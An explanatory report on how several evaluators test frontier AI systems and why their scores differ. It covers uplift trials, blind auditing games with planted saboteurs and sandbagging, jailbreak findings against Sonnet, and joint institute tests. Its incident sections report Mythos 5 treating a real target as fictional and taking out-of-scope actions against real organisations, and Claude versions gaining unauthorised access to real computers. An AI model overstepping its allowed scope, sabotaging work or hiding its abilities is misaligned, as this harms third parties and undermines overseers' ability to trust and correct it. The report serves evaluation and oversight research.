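Averaging can help when some estimates are too high and others too low, as can happen with flood models. Capability tests are more likely to err on the low side, because weak elicitation makes an AI system look less capable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that aim to find the upper bound of a dangerous capability. But testers can observe only the capability they manage to elicit, so even their best result is strictly a lower bound.

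Suppose the four evaluators find that Heron took over their practice networks in 20%, 30%, 40% and 70% of attempts. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at 50%. The decision then depends on how the developer combines the scores:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average | 40% | Keep the existing safeguards |
| Use the highest score | 70% | Strengthen the safeguards |
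| Look at the spread | 50 percentage points | Find out why the scores differ before release |

If the fourth evaluator simply gave Heron better tools, its 70% is the most informative score. The other three scores measure Heron used less skilfully, so they do not cast doubt on the fourth. An average of all four would mostly reflect the three weaker tests.

The highest score can also be wrong. Heron may have seen the fourth evaluator's tasks during training, or the network may have been unrealistically easy to attack. The evaluator could check the first possibility by writing new tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. If Heron's score then fell to 35%, the highest sound result would be the 40% from another evaluator, and the developer could keep its existing safeguards for now. The 40% would still be a lower bound, which could rise as people found better ways to use Heron.

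Another reason to check the highest score is that it may be due to luck, especially when there are many evaluators. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 40% on every network and each of four evaluators makes only ten attempts. Each evaluator has about a 17% chance of seeing six or more successes, but there is about a 52% chance that at least one of them will. With 100 attempts each, the chance that any of them sees a success rate above 50% falls to about 7%. A developer that uses the highest score therefore needs to base it on many attempts or repeat the test that produced it.

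The threshold also depends on how often an attacker can try. If Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 on "Cooling Tower" reflect its true rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts may not be independent, because a defender who notices the first one could block the rest. Evaluators must also decide how much elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. A score that took a team of specialists a month to achieve is good evidence of what Heron can do, but it may overstate the danger from a lone novice.

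### Testing whether AI helps people

Researchers can compare flood maps with satellite images, which contain errors but at least show a real flood. Nobody has a similar record of the catastrophes that AI systems might cause. For many threats, the nearest substitute is an uplift study, a controlled trial of how much an AI system helps people.

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples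 did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

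These results make a very large effect unlikely for novices using the AI systems of mid-2025, but they are weak evidence against a modest one. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Many participants made limited use of the AI systems, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for help.

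A benchmark would have given a different impression. OpenAI's o3, one of the AI systems in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Several evaluators using such questions could all have agreed that o3 would greatly help a novice, and only a trial like this one would have exposed their shared error.

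The trial result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI systems. The 2025 systems often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while the 2026 systems were more accurate. Repeating the trial might therefore show a larger effect, although better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work.

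In computer security, results went out of date within months. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the American research organisation RAND gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom could use AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but most effects on complete attacks were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, as Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The AI system's safeguards also blocked requests from half of the people with AI access.

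The RAND team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets an AI system act on a computer by itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The retest used newer AI systems and also used them differently, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. But it shows that a trial's finding of little uplift applies only to the AI systems and tools available at the time.

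Trials from different organisations are also hard to compare, because each organisation chooses its own participants. In the laboratory trial, half the novices were studying or had studied biological sciences. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a group of ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a trial of weapons planning, and required participants in its biological part to have passed at least one relevant college course. If three such trials gave different results for the same AI system, the cause might be who took part.

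Amazon's trial also shows why the comparison group matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared people who planned an attack with an AI system, with only the internet, or with the internet first and the AI system later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some AI-assisted plans earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the internet alone only for radiological weapons. Without the internet-only group, an evaluator judging only the quality of the instructions would have reported a danger from more types of weapon.

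The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, used a different baseline. It compared how much Reflection's system helped a novice with how much an existing system, Kimi K3, did. The trial was small and covered one pathogen, and its results were not statistically significant. The consultancy Nemesys Insights helped write the grading criteria and also worked on Amazon's trial. If its experts misunderstand what holds attackers back, both developers could make the same mistake.

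Even a much better trial would reveal little about very rare outcomes. Suppose an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A trial the size of the laboratory one would produce no successes in either group about 92% of the time, so it would probably miss this tenfold increase. Trials also use safe stand-ins for parts of an attack, and few volunteers resemble the unusually determined or skilled person who might attempt a real one.

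### Learning from real incidents

Incidents show what an AI system does outside a planned test, and sometimes expose assumptions testers did not know they were making. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a security incident at AISI in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced arguments that its target, the maintainer of some shared software, was a fictional character created for the exercise. One argument was that the designers must have left a way in, and this route was the only one it had found. The investigators pointed out that this was circular, because it assumed the route was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also took computer dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026.

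This is evidence that an AI system can mistake a real target for a simulated one, which testers studying only sealed practice networks might never learn. But a single incident cannot show how often this happens, or whether other AI systems would do the same. Investigators also learn only about incidents that someone notices. They cannot calculate how often AI systems' attacks succeed from a record of successful attacks without also counting the failed or undetected ones.

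The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Even if the chance of one were 63% a year, and each year were independent, three years would pass without one about 5% of the time. Hydrologists face a similar problem with the 1,000-year flood, but they can extrapolate from decades of smaller floods on the same river. A record of incidents with older AI systems is a poorer guide, because newer systems can do things that older ones could not.

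### Planting the answer

Researchers can also create a known answer by training an AI system to have a particular flaw. They then ask auditors to find the flaw, without telling them which systems have it, and can score the auditors' conclusions against the known answer. Marks and colleagues used this design, called a blind auditing game, in 2025.

Anthropic used it to test its own pre-release audits, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The team prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results and decide which versions were saboteurs.

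Bowman classified all five versions correctly. He gave the saboteurs a more than 97% chance of trying to harm the company, and each of the other two less than 50%. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test was easy in one respect, because the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

The automated auditor's overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but these warnings were lost when it averaged scores across thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The same problem could arise if four evaluators each sent organisers only an average score.

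This exercise had one auditor, so it could not show whether different auditors would miss the same flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to a flood inter-comparison with *AuditBench*, which tested 13 sets of auditing tools on 56 AI systems. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to a country, using four combinations of training methods. An automated investigator examined every system 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another AI system judged whether any guess was right.

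With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, and the worst lowered it to 22.3%. Summaries from Petri, a program that holds test conversations automatically, lowered overall success to 30.9% but helped the investigator find one behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. Chat alone did better on another behaviour, involving animal welfare, with 60 successes to 37. An organiser who picked only the tool with the better average would have lost many of the other's successes.

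AuditBench has more than 11,000 runs, each with a known answer, so researchers could calculate how often two tools miss the same behaviour. That would not show how often separate organisations make the same mistakes, because every investigator ran on the same AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The success rates also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on systems trained with documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less with systems trained on examples of it. Auditors may also do worse against concealment. Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that auditors in a blind exercise at AISI could not reliably distinguish AI systems trained to hide their abilities from ordinary ones.

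A planted flaw is the only one of these substitutes with a known answer. But researchers can plant only the flaws they think of, so an auditor who finds all of them might still miss other dangers. The exercise also cannot show how common such flaws are in ordinary AI systems, or how likely one is to lead to a catastrophe.

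## What have shared evaluations of AI systems found?

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same AI system on the same questions and published their separate scores. This comes close to the design of a flood model inter-comparison, although the questions covered school mathematics and reading. Evaluators have also jointly tested dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but in those cases they used different tests, tested different versions or published only some of the results.

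### One AI system, three scores

The three institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024 to improve the testing of AI systems. For the network's pilot exercise they chose Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so they did not depend on a developer for access. All three tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a prompt that included eight worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their initial scores as 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

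The institutes shared their code and read the AI system's answers together to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of its reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test setup had caused more than half of the apparent mistakes. The British and American institutes had reported margins of error of about half a percentage point, but such margins cover chance variation within one setup and would not have revealed a six-point error caused by the setup itself.

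On the SQuAD2.0 reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team got 82.7 after asking for step-by-step reasoning, writing more detailed instructions and spending extra time improving them. Each score is a valid measure of what the AI system did with a certain amount of elicitation. But if a safety framework had set its threshold at 80, only the American institute would have reported that the system had crossed it.

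The institutes could tell that one gap came from a fault and the other from elicitation because they had recorded their choices and exchanged their logs. They could not have learned this from the scores alone.

### Faults that every tester shares

The network's second exercise tested how well AI systems follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It had two parts, one on hacking and one on fraud and leaks of private information, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues report the results of both in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

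In the hacking tests, the British and Australian institutes and the European Union's AI Office tested two openly available AI systems, labelled E and F in the report, on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and the easier InterCode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each puzzle, with the same tools and the same limit on how much text the system could process. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. This design worked well for measuring each setting's effect, but it could not show how much the three teams' results would have differed if each had designed its own test.

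Most of the changes mattered little. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and neither did doubling the text limit, even though System E had reached the limit in 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. It mostly used the extra text unproductively. System E was sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random an AI system's output is. Its average score on InterCode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while System F was much less sensitive. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two systems, but readers can catch the error because the detailed results are public.

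The institutes also found faults in the puzzles. In InterCode, a keyword search found signs of a technical problem in 40% of System F's failed attempts and 13% of System E's. For one puzzle, the test computer could not download a file that was available on the internet, and both systems failed all ten times. Another puzzle's instructions misnamed the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

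Every evaluator who used the puzzles unchanged would share faults like these. The institutes found the faults by reading records of what the systems had done, a step that comparing final scores would not have required. Seah and colleagues note that a more capable system could probably have worked around the faults, so the puzzles were not impossible, though the scores may be too low.

In the part on fraud and leaks, the Singapore institute ran the main tests and the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the results, so this part mainly compared graders. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another disagreed on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. In one case, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent should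 send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

On tasks involving sensitive information, one AI system passed about 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English, which made it look safer in Farsi. But its tools also failed much more often in Farsi. Canadian researchers who knew Farsi concluded that the system was often trying to follow the harmful instructions and failing, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the tool failures better than the idea that the system was more cautious in Farsi.

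### Conflicting results from Britain and America

In late 2024, the American and British institutes also tested two unreleased AI systems together, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new system with several existing ones. To test hacking skills, the American institute used the 40 public puzzles in Cybench, and the British institute used 47 puzzles, 32 of them private. The British scores below are for the puzzles that the institute rated as suitable for a "cybersecurity apprentice".

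| New AI system | American test: new system | American test: best existing system | British test: new system | British test: best existing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 46% | 46% |

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Sonnet scored slightly behind the best existing system on the American test and ahead of it on the British test. o1 had a clear lead on the American test but none on the British test. A reader's impression of how far each system had advanced could therefore depend on which institute's results they saw.

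Some of this may be chance. In the American test, Sonnet was behind by only one puzzle and o1 was ahead by four. With 40 puzzles, the standard error of o1's score is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39), or about 8 percentage points. The number of attempts also matters. The American scores in the table count a puzzle as solved if the AI system succeeded at least once in ten attempts. When the institute averaged over single attempts, o1's lead shrank from ten points to five. Because the institutes used different puzzles and agent software, nobody can tell from the scores how much each of these differences contributed.

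The o1 figures come from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). NIST's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1's British score as 36%, which would put it ten points behind. Sonnet had scored 36% a month earlier, so the figure in the summary may be a copying mistake.

The British institute's own results also changed between the two reports. Its best score at this level among four AI systems (the two versions of Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o) was 36% in November and 46% in December. At least one of the four therefore gained ten points or more in a month, which is more than Sonnet's lead in the November test. The institute may have improved its agent software or changed how it counted successes.

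The gap was larger in software engineering. The American institute tested how well o1 could improve other AI programs and found it about level with the best existing system, at 48% against 49%. The British institute used private software tasks and found o1 well behind, at 50% against 67%. The tests covered different skills, so both results could be right.

Both institutes found that they could get past Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make an AI system answer requests it should refuse. The American institute succeeded in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, and the British institute succeeded routinely with a mixture of public and private ones. This agreement is convincing because each institute directly demonstrated the weakness. The institutes have since tested several versions of a defence against jailbreaks before Anthropic released new systems,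 according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The British institute withheld its biology findings from both joint tests, so readers cannot check whether the two institutes agreed about one of the most serious threats. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the institutes' tests but omits their results, so comparing them with OpenAI's own requires reading the separate documents side by side.

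### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's systems

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released AI systems and published the findings. The companies wanted to know how the systems tend to behave under pressure, and did not try to estimate how likely the systems were to cause real harm. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own systems. Taken alone, this resembles running one flood model on six rivers, since one company's tests were applied to six systems.

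OpenAI had designed the tests for its own AI systems, which made a fair comparison difficult. Its systems accept a separate layer of instructions from software developers, and Claude had no equivalent. For fairness, OpenAI left this layer out of a test in which the AI system had to tutor a student without revealing the answer. With the layer, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's exceeded 0.98. The hurricane modellers had made a similar compromise when they removed the levees.

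Some of the tests replayed attacks that people had developed against particular OpenAI systems, so Claude could do well on them and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. On 13 scenarios designed to provoke deception, each run 100 times, there was almost no difference between the companies' systems. OpenAI's might have been expected to do worse, because the testers had developed almost all of the scenarios against its smaller reasoning systems.

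The most instructive problem was an automatic grader's misjudgement of some answers. OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as asking how people had done something in the past. The grader gave the Claude systems somewhat lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and attributed most of the gap to the grader. It recognised blunt refusals but often misjudged answers that steered the user towards something harmless, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against disabled people and families. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen tenants, which the grader marked as a failure.

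The grader's errors depended on each system's style of refusing, so they distorted the comparison as well as the scores. If the errors had lowered every system's score equally, the ranking would have stayed the same. OpenAI deserves credit for checking a result that favoured its own products, but its staff chose which answers to review. A second team grading the same answers would have provided a stronger check.

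Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the systems. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI's jailbreak tests had also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 relatively weak, so tests designed by two competitors support the same conclusion about them. The results differed for o4-mini, which had resisted most of OpenAI's jailbreaks. The companies may have measured different things, and without a common protocol it is hard to tell whether their results conflict.

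The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did more to widen the range of tests than to measure how much their results vary. Anthropic's scenarios covered areas that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic argued that no single research team could explore every useful design, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

### How large was the jump with Mythos Preview?

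Sometimes several organisations test an AI system separately and someone compares their results afterwards, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and explained much of the disagreement.

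Two versions had been circulating under the same name. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Anthropic's programme received a much stronger one. Both AI systems were also near the maximum score on several of the older benchmarks, so those tests could show little difference between them. The sceptics could therefore have measured accurately and still been wrong about the stronger version.

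Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit security flaws, into one index. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The ranges overlap, but newer and harder benchmarks showed large gaps between the two systems. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from four sets of tests, only one of which was Anthropic's own. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also describes a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws therefore has good support from outside the company.

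The benchmarks in the index measure success differently. Many use the average result of a single attempt, while OpenAI's simulated network tests require only one success in 16 attempts. If an AI system has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will score 10% under the first rule and about 81% under the second. A reader who found these two figures in different companies' reports could easily mistake the gap for a difference in capability.

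The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its AI system, so people were also searching much harder. Older systems might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

Mythos Preview did less well in a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard case because experts and other AI tools had already examined it heavily, so there may have been little left to find. Other organisations were more impressed, and Mozilla compared the system to elite security researchers.

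Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in code, but that its advantage over earlier systems for the same money was uncertain. It was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Giving Mythos Preview and an older system the same code and budget would directly test how much more it finds for the money, which public reports written for other purposes cannot do.

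### How close did each exercise come?

The pilot came closest to meeting all four conditions of a sound inter-comparison, but it did not test a dangerous capability.

| Exercise | Evaluators | One fixed snapshot | Common protocol | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's 2024 pilot | Three institutes | Yes | Mostly | Each institute's scores |
| Network's hacking tests | Three institutes | Yes, for each of two systems | Yes, with planned changes | Results by setting, AI systems unnamed |
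| American and British tests of o1 and Sonnet | Two institutes | Yes, for each system | No | British biology results withheld |
| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | Two companies | Public versions | No | Findings from both companies |
| Mythos Preview | Several, working separately | No | No | Varied by evaluator |

All five compared tests of AI systems' abilities or behaviour. None had several organisations independently produce a complete risk assessment from the same evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) came nearer in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, where they judged the risk of Anthropic's AI systems acting against human interests on their own to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the assessment with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Outside review can expose weak arguments, but the reviewers started from Anthropic's reasoning and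 conclusion. If several organisations each wrote an assessment before seeing the others, the results would show more clearly how much the conclusion depends on who produces it.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which draws on some of its experience and is intended for third-party evaluators. The document covers test settings, scoring, elicitation and the search for faults. These topics include the main causes of the differences in the pilot. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a proposal from Canada's institute on what evaluators should publish. Evaluators would be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil a test, such as sensitive biological data. Under such a rule, the American and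 British institutes might have been able to publish whether their biology results agreed without revealing the questions.

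## How does a developer's control of the tested system break the design?

The institutes in the network's pilot could download Llama-3.1 405B and test it without asking its developer. But most leading AI systems run only on their developers' computers, so a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its AI systems or checks its claims) depends on what the developer supplies. Flood model developers also controlled their own software, but others could observe the floods without their permission. Anyone could survey the River Severn, and satellites photographed the flood at Lokoja.

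### Which version do the evaluators receive?

In the English benchmark, every flood model developer received the same ground heights and inflows, and readers of the report could check them. Evaluators of an unreleased AI system receive a snapshot that the developer picks, often while still changing the system. In the autumn of 2025, the AI Security Institute tested "an early snapshot" of an Anthropic system and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested another pre-release snapshot, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Both sent summaries of their first findings to Anthropic, which could compare them with its own results for the snapshots and the final version, a sensible check that an evaluator with only the snapshot cannot make.

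Which version is tested can matter a great deal, as the confusion over the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Longer testing can widen the gap between the tested and released versions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a system may change so much over 20 working days that the two no longer resemble each other.

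Adding evaluators does not solve this problem. Suppose the released system can take over a practice network in 60% of attempts, the snapshot can do it in 40%, and the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at 50%. Each evaluator's result varies around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors are unrelated, so the effective number of evaluators is the same as the actual number, N. As an estimate of the released system, their average has a typical error of:

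√(20² + 10² ÷ N) percentage points

| Evaluators | Typical error | Chance that the average is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 points | 84% |
| 4 | 20.6 points | 98% |
| 25 | 20.1 points | Over 99.99% |

Going from one evaluator to 25 removes only about two points of error and makes the wrong decision almost certain. The 25 evaluators could honestly publish a narrow margin of error, because they would have measured the snapshot precisely. A single evaluator testing the released version would have a typical error of 10 points and only a 16% chance of reaching the wrong decision.

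Versions that precede release also matter. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want to test AI systems during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, a comparison would need several snapshots of the same system during development, and the developer would have to agree to supply them.

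### Safeguards and settings

Aerts and colleagues advised users of flood maps to check first whether a map includes flood defences. Readers of an AI evaluation likewise need to know whether the safeguards were on. Evaluators turn safeguards off to test what a system can do, and leave them on to test what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

In 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access, which it had deliberately allowed, and without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release systems such as Fable 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the system took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate from these tests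 would be a poor estimate of how often a Fable 5 customer would see the same behaviour. Another evaluator who tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on could report a much lower rate, and both results could be right.

A developer's published results can also differ from how its product performs. OpenAI noted that its cybersecurity results for GPT-6 Astra reflect special access, not the standard configuration. An outsider who repeated the tests on the public version might get lower scores and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated.

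Developers also choose how long the AI system reasons before it answers. OpenAI said in its August update on GPT-5.6 that it runs safety tests, such as those for forbidden content, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Each choice suits its purpose, but together they leave untested how well the system refuses harmful requests at the setting where it is most capable.

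The English benchmark specified the grid and the friction value, so readers could see that Flowroute-i's hump test was not comparable because it was run with extra friction. AI evaluators have no such standard configuration, so they depend on the developer to tell them what is switched on in the system they are testing.

### How much can evaluators see, and for how long?

Florida's inspectors can examine a flood model's trade secrets, but AI evaluators often have to work with much less. Charnock and colleagues reviewed public reports on outside testing and proposed three levels of access:

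| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI system | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Also train it further on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities of its words | Also inspect and change its internal calculations |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system's standing instructions and tools, and statements about the developer's own tests | Also a detailed description of the developer's test methods and settings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
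| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk systems | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Researchers call these levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box. The levels are the paper's interpretation of a European code of practice, which calls for developers to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term exactly.

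Deeper access can reveal what ordinary questioning would miss. Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times and sees only the answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the evaluator can also see the probability the system assigns to each possible word, one question may be enough to find it. Training the system further can help show whether it fails a task because it lacks the ability or because it has learned to refuse.

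Charnock and colleagues think companies can provide Level 2 access because existing technical and legal protections can handle the risks. They found no case of outsiders trying white-box access on an AI system that the public cannot download. The evidence for its benefits therefore comes from openly available systems and may not apply fully to larger, private ones. The paper also relies on public information from before 2026, so it may understate how much access companies were giving.

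Evaluators often had less time than even the first level requires. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually cannot build new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Extra information also helps them little if they don't have time to read it.

Sometimes a developer describes its results without showing them. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful, but it leaves the comparison to OpenAI. The analysts in England had Flowroute-i's figures, so they could see that the model had lost water. They would not have learned this from a statement by the model's developer that its results were consistent with everyone else's.

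Unequal access would also complicate an AI inter-comparison. If one evaluator could train the system further and another could only question it, a difference between their results might come from access, skill or both. Organisers could learn from that difference if they had planned the variation in access, as the network's institutes did when they changed one setting at a time, but they would learn much less if access varied because each evaluator had negotiated a different contract.

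### Choosing the evaluators and the tests

Participation in the Environment Agency's benchmark was by open invitation, and a university set the tests. In AI, developers usually invite the evaluators. OpenAI, for example, describes "inviting external experts" to test its systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says developers engage outside assessors at "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer judges which times and depths those are.

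A developer could choose evaluators with weak tests, and readers would not know whom it had turned down. Néelz and Pender's table of skipped tests showed flood model users who was missing and why. A developer could easily publish a similar list of the evaluators who asked for access to its AI system, with its reasons for any refusals.

Evaluators may also need the developer's goodwill for their next project. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have provided access and tokens (the units of text used to measure AI use), which it uses for evaluations and research. An evaluator that loses access loses much of its ability to work, though the arrangement is not evidence that METR has softened a finding.

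Developers that rely on the same outside specialist can end up with the same errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which versions of Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Any other developer using the same setup could have had the same problem. Two companies' results from that partner's tests would therefore be less independent than the companies themselves.

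### Publishing only some of the results

Heriot-Watt published the developers' results on the same graphs, even when the results reflected badly on the developers. AI evaluators often have to negotiate what they can publish. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that Anthropic's outside evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, so METR's conclusions were its own, though readers might not see all the evidence for them.

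Developers can also influence a comparison by choosing which of their results to publish. One example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 openly available systems together received 29.7%. A company with more data has more opportunity to tune its systems to what voters like.

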